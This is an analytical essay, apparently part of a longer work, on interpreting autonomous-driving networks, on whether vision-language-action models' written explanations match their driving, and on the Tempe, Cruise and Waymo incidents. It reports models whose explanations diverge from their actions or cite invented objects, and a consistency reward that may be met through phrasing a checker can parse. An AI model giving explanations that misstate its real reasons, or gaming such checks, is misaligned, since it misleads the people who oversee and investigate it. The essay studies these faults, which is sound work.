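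Researchers still use Integrated Gradients on driving models. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a model and finds that one has more highlighting around a vulnerable road user at the front left, which "may indicate" that this version uses an additional visual cue. The caution is justified, because such a map could show a person's outline even if the network had learned nothing about people. Methods that pass the randomisation test can also mislead. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites research in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy had never used.

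Even an accurate saliency map doesn't show why the highlighted parts of an image affected the decision. If it highlights a woman at the kerb, the car may be slowing down for her or speeding up to get past before she steps out. The network may also be using her only as a sign that a crossing is nearby.

Attention weights seem to offer a more direct answer. Many current planners are transformers, networks that compute how much information to take from each part of the input, and these weights are easy to display. To find out whether they identify the objects that matter, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran PlanT 2.0 through more than 80,000 simulated scenes. PlanT receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so they could delete one object at a time and see how the plan changed. They scored each object by

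R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, d / 1.5 m)

where Δv is the change in planned speed after the deletion and d is the average shift in the planned path. An object with R above 1 counted as relevant.

The table shows how well PlanT's attention weights identified the relevant objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways of combining the weights. These figures come from summing them all, which identified the largest share of the relevant objects. The last column uses a stricter setting that flags fewer objects. With another method, attention rollout, a larger share of the flagged objects were relevant.

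| Road (lanes per direction) | Found when one object is relevant | Found when two are relevant | Relevant when attention flags one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

On a simple road, attention almost always identifies the relevant object, because that is the vehicle directly ahead. But it also tends to identify the vehicle ahead as relevant when that vehicle has no effect on the plan. In one junction scene, attention was highest on a vehicle ahead that was already leaving the junction, and the method missed another vehicle crossing the car's path. An investigator who relied on attention after a crash there would have blamed the wrong vehicle. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that this bias toward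 the vehicle ahead comes from training, since PlanT learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle ahead.

Deleting objects is a better test than looking at attention, but it has weaknesses. If two slow cars block both lanes and either alone would make the car brake, deleting one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. The thresholds for counting an object as relevant are also high, so a pedestrian who makes the car slow down by 5 km/h counts as irrelevant. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set the thresholds at 2.0 metres per second (about 7 km/h) and 1.5 metres because PlanT's plans vary when the same objects are listed in a different order. In about one case in 100, reordering the list changed the planned speed by more than 7 km/h.

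Developers can also train a network to be easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) added a term to the training objective that makes different parts of the network respond to different, clearly bounded regions of the image. Their model committed fewer traffic infractions in the CARLA simulator than the version without the term, so making a network easier to interpret need not make it less safe. However, the resulting maps still show only which regions of the image the network responds to.

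### Splitting a planner's activity into features

Since neurons mix several features, some researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that splits a model's internal activity into a set of features, usually larger than the number of neurons, with only some features active at once. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applies this method to two research planners, GTRS and iPAD. Both planners predict how well each of many candidate trajectories would do on the PDM score. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as collisions, progress or traffic lights, while iPAD predicts the overall result.

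Motzkus and Bernhard left the planner's weights unchanged. For each candidate trajectory, they took the list of numbers x that the planner computes just before scoring it. The autoencoder converts x into a list of feature strengths z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

x ≈ D · z, where training minimises ‖x − D · z‖²

Each column of D is the pattern that one feature adds to x. For each trajectory, the autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This favors features that each explain something on their own.

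They compared twelve versions of the autoencoder for GTRS and chose one with 256 features, up to 64 of them active at a time. It reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in x. Even so, GTRS drove worse with the rebuilt numbers than with its own. Its EPDMS (the extended version of the PDM score) fell from 0.524 to 0.496, so the missing half per cent evidently contained something useful for driving. A version with 1,024 features scored 0.552, better than GTRS without an autoencoder, but it spread information about the car's own motion over more features, which made them harder to interpret.

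Motzkus and Bernhard named the features by looking at the scenes in which each was most active and grouping features that tended to be active together. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to straight roads and a third to vehicles ahead. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

They also traced features back to the camera image, but they warn that the resulting maps can mislead. Weather and lighting have no particular location in the image, and the car's own speed doesn't appear in it at all.

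A feature can be active without supporting the chosen plan. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active, presumably because a left turn was possible, but it lowered the score of the selected trajectory, which went straight on. A saliency map would have highlighted the markings without showing that they counted against the plan.

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the images from iPAD's rear camera, none of the feature activations changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera, and concluded that iPAD could do well on the training data without it. This fits the benchmark's scoring, which doesn't penalise a car for being hit from behind. If iPAD had to brake hard for a child, the rear camera would not help it take account of a lorry close behind.

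### Switching features off

A name based on example scenes is only a guess about what a feature does. To measure its effect on GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced the feature's strength with its average value and recorded how much each output changed:

influence of feature i on output h = average of |fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with zᵢ at its average)|

Here fₕ is the part of GTRS that computes output h from the features. Because everything else stays the same, a change in the output shows that the feature affects it.

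The "car ahead" features influenced every output, including the one for traffic lights. Some of this influence makes sense, because a car ahead limits progress and could be hit. When Motzkus and Bernhard looked at trajectories likely to hit the car ahead, these features rightly had much more influence on the collision outputs. But a car ahead doesn't determine whether a trajectory obeys a traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute that link to the recordings, in which drivers often come up close behind another car at junctions and lights. GTRS had learned the correlation, much as the imitation network with the dashboard light learned to brake when that light was on.

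The correlation seems to have done little harm on the benchmark, where GTRS scored 0.999 for obeying traffic lights. It could matter in a less typical scene, such as when the car ahead runs a red light. A good score on ordinary scenes wouldn't have revealed GTRS's dependence on the correlation.

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene.

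| Measure (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| PDM score | 0.605 | 0.690 | +0.085 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| No imminent collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | +0.000 |
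| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The altered planner also outscored the original GTRS without an autoencoder, which scored 0.524. Its at-fault collision score rose about two-thirds of the way to a perfect 1, while progress fell by 16 per cent. In Motzkus and Bernhard's examples, the planner switched from fast, risky trajectories to slower ones that kept to the lane.

The change was partly a repair, because nobody wants a car to leave the road. It also shifted the balance between values, making people near the car safer but passengers' trips longer. This exchange raises the EPDMS score because of the metric's weights. A loss of 0.1 in progress lowers the score by only about 0.03 points if nothing else changes, while an at-fault collision with a road user reduces a plan's score to zero. Someone who accepts those weights will approve of the new behaviour. But the researchers never chose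 how much progress to give up for how much safety, and they discovered the trade-off only after switching off three features.

Motzkus and Bernhard changed the planner's behaviour by switching off features 177, 59 and 71, but they don't explain the change because they don't say what those features stand for. They also don't compare it with switching off three random features. That comparison would be useful because EPDMS ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across the standard autoencoders they tried, even with no features deliberately switched off. The planner is evidently sensitive to small disturbances, some of which happen to improve its score.

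The study used recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, not a car on the road, and many of the scenes came from the same places or from moments apart on the same drive. Motzkus and Bernhard accept that a complete dictionary of features generally can't be built. None of the features they name is specific to pedestrians or cyclists, and they didn't test any moral dilemmas, so their results can't show how GTRS would weigh a cyclist's risk against a passenger's. To test that, researchers would need features that reliably represent the danger to each person, and would need to vary them in scenes where protecting one would endanger the other.

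Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, came closer to testing how a planner responds to people. They trained a planner with one front camera on Waymo's public driving data, then edited the images to add pedestrians or stop signs, or to turn green lights red. They recorded which features responded to each edit and, separately, strengthened each of those features by hand to measure whether the planner braked more. The effect went in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. A feature that becomes more active when a pedestrian appears may therefore do little to slow the car.

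The features of this planner also depended less on the camera image than on the route command and the car's recent motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of their variation, and for another 18.5 per cent in combination with the command and motion. The command and motion accounted for 67 per cent without the image. These shares depend partly on the three commands and two motion histories that Gagvani and colleagues chose for the test. All their driving tests were open-loop, so altering a feature never changed how the car actually moved.

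Names for features may also stop applying when a network is retrained. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to models that control robots, notes that training an autoencoder on each model produces a separate set of features for each. A company that retrained its driving network might therefore have to identify and test the features again.

### Causes, repairs and blame

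Mirzaie and Rosenhahn point out that without intermediate outputs, it is hard to find where an error began, for instance after a collision with the woman at the kerb. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the usual alternative as expensive rounds of collecting new data and retraining, based mainly on guesses.

A sparse autoencoder could help narrow down the cause. If a feature that reliably responds to pedestrians stayed inactive, the network probably missed the pedestrian. If the feature was active but switching it off does not change the plan, the network detected her but did not use that information. Neither of the two driving studies has shown that such a feature exists.

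Even when developers correctly identify the cause of a fault, they may not be able to fix it without side effects. For example, if they switch off the "car ahead" features everywhere in GTRS to stop it from judging traffic lights by the car ahead, the collision outputs lose information they need. Because GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, developers could try to cut only the link to the traffic-light output. iPAD has no such separate link because it predicts a single overall score. Retraining either planner on new examples could change any of its weights, including those behind behaviour developers did not mean to change.

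Opacity also makes it harder to say who is to blame. Héder imagines two automated cars that are identical except that one is pale grey and the other bright yellow. Pedestrians notice the grey car less, so it has more accidents. Human-driven grey cars may hit more people too, but nobody regulates car colours for that reason, because the law holds the driver responsible. A driverless car has no driver to hold responsible, so responsibility falls on the design and the designer, who may never have considered the effect of colour.

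A learned correlation can surprise the network's developers in the same way. A developer might truthfully say that nobody knew the network judged traffic lights by the car ahead. Whether that is an excuse depends on whether the developer should have checked, and studies like this one weaken the excuse by showing how to check. Compensation is simpler, because a law could make the company pay for every collision its cars cause without requiring victims to prove anything about the network. But a court deciding whether the company was negligent still needs to know what the company could have discovered beforehand.

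### Human drivers are opaque too

Nobody can read a human driver's reasons from brain cells, and a driver who has just hit someone may sincerely give a false account of why. Licensing authorities assess people by watching them drive, and courts deal with accidents later. Defenders of learned driving can ask why a network should face a stricter test, especially when Waymo's cars, by the company's own count, have had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A pedestrian would be right to prefer an opaque driver who hits fewer people to a transparent one who hits more.

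There is good reason not to keep a safer car off the road merely because nobody can explain its network. There is less reason to rely on outcomes alone, because crash rates reveal little about rare situations. A driving examiner also sees only a few situations, but can assume that a candidate who stops for an adult at a crossing will stop for a child in a dinosaur costume, because people understand what a crossing is for. The examiner can't assume this of a network, which may have stopped for the adult because the car ahead stopped.

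*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a model on whether it gets both the decision and the reason for it right. The model's joint F1 score, which reflects both wrong and missing answers, was 48.7 per cent. An F1 score is not the share of cases in which the model made the right decision for the right reason, although the paper treats it that way. The score also doesn't separate wrong decisions from right decisions with wrong reasons. The result does show that a model's reasons can be tested against their own standard, as well as its driving.

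Human mistakes are also spread over millions of drivers. If one person misjudges cyclists at dusk, only the cyclists that person meets are in danger. If a network has the same weakness, every car that runs the software has it too. Developers can correct the fault in all of them with one update, which is an advantage over human drivers, but they first have to know about the fault.

The comparison with people also leaves out that engineers can run experiments on a network that nobody can run on a brain. They can replay the moments before a collision, remove the parked van or the car ahead, and see whether the plan changes. They can also switch a feature off and run the scene again. These tests don't require a full understanding of the weights, but they do require the recordings and access to the software, which a company can refuse to share.

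## Whether explanations in words match the driving

A vision-language-action model writes down a reason before it acts, but that reason may not be what caused the action. For example, the model might write "slowing for the child on the left" and then brake because the car ahead did. If the written reasons were reliable, they would give investigators a cause to start from and could make such experiments less necessary. Several research groups have tested how closely the written reasons match the driving.

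### How a model learns to write explanations

Most of these tests include Nvidia's Alpamayo models. According to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation. A second network then produces a trajectory for the next six seconds. It can draw on the first network's internal calculations for the images and motion as well as for the text, so the trajectory may or may not depend on the explanation.

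The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some models in which the text and trajectory come from the same visual features and the trajectory doesn't depend on the text. If a child is visible to both parts of the network, both outputs may be correct, but changing the text wouldn't change how the car drives.

Alpamayo-R1 learned to write explanations from 700,000 labelled video segments. For sudden events, the labelled moment is about half a second before the human driver reacts. The labeller lists possible causes from the two seconds before that moment, watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and writes a sentence linking the causes to the driver's action. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people verified roughly a tenth. This procedure keeps the labels from citing events the driver could not yet have seen. But GPT-5 and the human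 labellers can only infer from the video why the driver braked, so the model learns to give the reasons an onlooker would give.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to make the labelled text and the recorded trajectory as probable as possible together:

P(text, trajectory | scene) = P(text | scene) × P(trajectory | scene, text)

The first factor rises when the model's text resembles the label, and the second rises when its trajectory resembles the recorded one. If the images are enough to predict the trajectory, the model can do well on both factors without using its text to predict the trajectory.

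Learning to explain seems to improve the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted trajectories was off by 0.87 metres on average, against 0.99 metres for a version trained without text. In 75 simulated scenes, the model left the road in 11 per cent of cases instead of 17. Practice in writing about children and roadworks may improve the visual features that the trajectory network uses, so these results don't prove that the car acts on its explanations.

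### Nvidia's consistency score

Nvidia then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. A large language model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against the labelled one. To score consistency between explanation and driving, a program converted the trajectory into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate" and compared them with the manoeuvre described in the text. The model earned 1 point if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either didn't or if the program couldn't interpret the text. The table shows the results for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters.

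| Training | Explanation grade | Consistency | Average trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for explanations and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for explanations, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded a driving model only for its explanations, the explanations improved but matched the driving less often. A developer who judged the model by its explanations alone would have missed the growing mismatch.

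The consistency reward corrected the problem, but it checks only the stated manoeuvre, not the stated reason. If the car slows for a red light and the model writes that it is slowing for a child, the model still earns the reward. Nvidia also trained the model to produce the same kind of match that it then reported, so some of the gain may come from phrasing that the checking program can interpret.

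Independent evidence on this training is less favourable. In a human evaluation in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories of Alpamayo models while their explanations stayed the same or got worse, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026).

### Changing the text

A direct way to find out whether a car follows its explanation is to change the explanation and keep the images the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They deleted the text, replaced it with dots, or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". A network may react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

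effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between the new and original trajectories. For comparison, it was also measured with the cameras blanked. ORION was tested on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and the other three models on 349 real driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

| Effect in metres | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
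|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Text replaced with dots | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Cameras blanked (total shift) | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on its meaning. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, shifting by up to a fifth as much as it did when its cameras were blanked. That is a substantial effect, since blanking the cameras removes the car's view of the road.

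Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's explanation had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it, and the model still planned much the same path. A false explanation, however, can push the car off that path. The text can therefore influence the driving, but these edits don't show that the original explanation was the reason for the manoeuvre.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) found that ORION's explanations agreed well with its actions but didn't influence them. Alpamayo 1.5's explanations did influence its actions, although the two agreed poorly. An evaluator who only checked for agreement would have wrongly trusted ORION more.

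*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result, in which replacing Alpamayo-1.5's explanation with ones that prescribed conflicting behaviour did not change the model's trajectory. But this test used a single scene, so it is much weaker evidence than the 349 events.

### Changing the scene

If a model swerves because of a stopped lorry, removing the lorry should change both the explanation and the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object a model had named, along with its shadow and reflections. They prepared 425 cases for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. In the cases they evaluated, the new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text did depend on the images.

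The trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues don't count how often this happened.

Even when a model's explanation and trajectory change together, the explanation may not have caused the trajectory to change. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that its trajectory shifted 5.3 times as far when the explanation also changed. A severe disturbance could alter both outputs separately.

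Chembu and colleagues asked models directly about the causes of a car's driving. They count an object as an active cause if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A green light can be an active cause, but a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing becomes one only by stepping out. On 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes, the best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, though part of this low score may be due to unreadable answers, which counted as wrong.

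The models' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their trajectories (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The result still shows that a model can do well at either answering questions or planning trajectories without doing well at the other. For example, UniDrive-VLA had the smallest trajectory error but came seventh on the questions.

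### Comparing the stated manoeuvre with the planned one

Researchers can also compare a model's text with its trajectory without changing anything. Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

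The comparison probably understates how well Alpamayo's explanations match its driving, because it ignores the shape of the road. Yu and colleagues describe a plan to "nudge left" that ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But the road curved right, and the car had moved left within its lane, as the text described, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

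Yu and colleagues checked 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 against both the road scene and the planned trajectory. Two of the researchers labelled them by hand, first judging each explanation without looking at the trajectory. They rejected 50 explanations, 43 of them for citing something that the images didn't support. They judged 61 of 75 explanations of lane keeping to be sound, but only 16 of 42 explanations of lane changes. Of the 100 sound explanations, 26 didn't match the planned trajectory, so 74 of the original 150 were both sound and consistent with it. The researchers had chosen scenes for variety, so the share in everyday driving may be different.

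Trajectories that didn't match their explanations were unsafe more often (seven of 26) than those that did (two of 74). A mismatch could therefore serve as a warning while the car is driving. It can't be the only warning, because a dangerous plan can also match its explanation. Yu and colleagues picked 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, and five of them matched their explanations.

### When language models do the scoring

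Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often have language models score the explanations. Yu and colleagues compared four models' verdicts with labels they had assigned by hand. Given only the trajectory's coordinates and speeds, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 mismatches but wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs. When it also received the car's position in the lane, it found 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged four matching pairs. Because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, rejected an explanation that it would stop.

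The human labels aren't perfect either. After a joint practice round, one researcher labelled most of the pairs alone. The second researcher labelled ten of them and agreed with the first on soundness for nine and on consistency for all ten. The two agreed less often on the hazardous scenes.

Language models can also misjudge what caused a manoeuvre. For *CausalDriveBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a diagram of the causes in each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of the diagrams. The most common error was listing an object as a cause when it had no effect on the car. Two other language models then graded the tested models' explanations, and their grades agreed closely (r = 0.97), but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

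Nvidia also uses a language model to grade the explanations. It names Cosmos-Reason as one possible grader, but the full Alpamayo-R1 model is built on Cosmos-Reason, so this grader might overlook the same things as the model it grades.

### What a crash investigator could learn

Suppose a car has hit the woman at the kerb, and its records include the explanations the model generated in the seconds before. Because these predate the collision, nobody could have shaped them to avoid blame, as a driver could when giving a statement afterwards.

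If the model's explanation was "stop for the pedestrian" but its planned trajectory did not stop, an investigator has good reason to look for the fault in the step from text to trajectory. If the explanation mentioned only the car ahead, the model may have failed to detect the pedestrian. But Nvidia's labels include only the causes that affected the decision, so the model may instead have detected the pedestrian and left her out because it predicted that she would wait.

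An explanation that matches what the car did is harder to use. If the model wrote "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slowed down too late, an investigator can't tell from the record whether it slowed because of her, or how the model weighed her safety against the risk of a lorry running into the car from behind. To find the cause, the investigator would need to rerun the recorded scene without her, and then with her present but the sentence changed.

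### Delay, invented objects and misplaced trust

A driving model takes longer to plan when it first writes an explanation. On Nvidia's test hardware, Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds to produce an explanation and a trajectory, while a version without text needed 29. Nearly all the difference came from writing 40 tokens, and a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. An explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel almost ten metres. Nvidia suggests that future models could write explanations only in critical or ambiguous situations. A developer could also have the model write its explanation after it acts, but then the explanation couldn't have caused the action.

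Invented objects are a more serious problem. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that the car was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Wu and colleagues describe sudden braking and swerving as risks of such errors, but don't measure how often they happen. If the trajectory depended more on the text, the explanations would reflect the car's decisions more accurately, but invented objects would also affect the steering more.

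A clear, sensible explanation on the dashboard may also lead people to trust the car too much. This matters most at level 2, where a driver who reads "slowing for the child on the left" may wait for the car to brake instead of braking. This effect is plausible but has not been measured. A manufacturer could display only explanations that a judge had checked against the trajectory. However, the judges in Yu and colleagues' study flagged at most two of the five dangerous plans that matched their explanations.

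## What road incidents show

Crash investigators have had sensor logs, video and the company's own account to work from, but seldom a written explanation from the car. In a few cases, this evidence was enough to trace the fault to a particular part of the software. Several of those faults lay at least partly in rules that engineers had written, rather than in anything a network had learned.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

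On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't regulate, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

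Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 71 km/h, and could have stopped in under 40 metres. Instead, its software repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Time before impact | Classified as | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
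| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The unstable labels were a perception fault, and the classifier was probably a trained network. But the software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. It therefore treated an object just relabelled "unknown" as stationary, even though the sensors had been following it across the road. The NTSB also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019). Better training of the classifier would not have fixed either design fault.

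Another design choice delayed the car's braking. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, and then did not brake for one second. Uber had added the delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. If the car had braked at once at seven metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set, it would have hit Herzberg at under 30 km/h instead of 63. That estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force, so the actual reduction in speed would have been smaller.

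The NTSB found that the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### San Francisco: pulling over with a woman under the car

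On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car had driven on after hitting a woman, and published the firm's analysis in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to move the car out of the lane after a minor side impact, but to keep it stopped after a frontal one. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent pointed out that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit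 something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

Perception clearly failed, though Exponent's findings don't establish whether the component that misjudged the impact had been trained. The car pulled over after the impact because it was designed to. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, since a stationary car in a traffic lane endangers other people, but the rule needed an exception for when someone was under the car or the car couldn't rule that out. Much of the damage came from this readable rule, so opaque networks don't explain every failure of automated driving.

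Cruise's first report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, on a crash in October 2023 left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA 1.5 million dollars and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the same year.

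### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas and other American states, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company explained why in unusual detail in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

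The cars had detected the buses and were stopped or stopping. But Waymo designs its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

Waymo's forecasts come from a trained network, according to its posts, though the filing doesn't specify whether the changed method was learned. Two reasonable aims conflicted, and the software prioritized courtesy to the bus over the safety of the children getting on or off it. The feature for priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until the predictions it used changed. The new predictions may well have been better on average, but they still led this older feature to do something illegal. This weakens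 one of Ullrich and colleagues' arguments for modular design, that a company can replace one component without proving the safety of the whole system again.

Waymo updated the software on all its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, after some had passed school buses. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by then, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a pupil was crossing (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). A lawyer for the district complained that five of the 19 came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in those five violations may not have had the update yet. The district asked Waymo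 to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up or dropped off, and NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed the company to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The assistant made the immediate error, but the design also let one wrong answer send a correctly stopped car past the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

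The violations continued into spring. Talk1370 reported that the NTSB added a case from 25 March to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

Most incidents came after the fix, which proves that it didn't end the problem but not that it achieved nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and some six months of school followed before the summer. Even if the number of incidents per month had halved, with the same number of cars, 60 per cent of the total would still have come after the fix. Outsiders can't work out the real rate because the totals are treated as confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned blog post *NHTSA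 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The engineer Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### The speed of the car in Santa Monica

The Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 was travelling at 17 miles per hour (27 km/h). According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the nine-year-old got out of the last car in a queue of five and ran across the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. She suffered minor injuries. Federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

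Waymo said that its car detected the girl and slowed to 6 miles per hour before hitting her. It also said that, according to its model, a human driver would have hit her at 14 miles per hour (The Washington Times (2026)). A collision at that speed involves more than five times as much energy as one at 6. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's fast reaction probably spared her a serious injury.

However, the comparison appears to give the human driver the same starting speed, so it tests reactions and leaves out whether 17 miles per hour was slow enough. The limit at the spot was 25, but about 40 feet (12 metres) further back it was 15. Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of what the lower speed would have done. With constant braking a over a distance d,

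(speed at impact)² = (starting speed)² − 2ad

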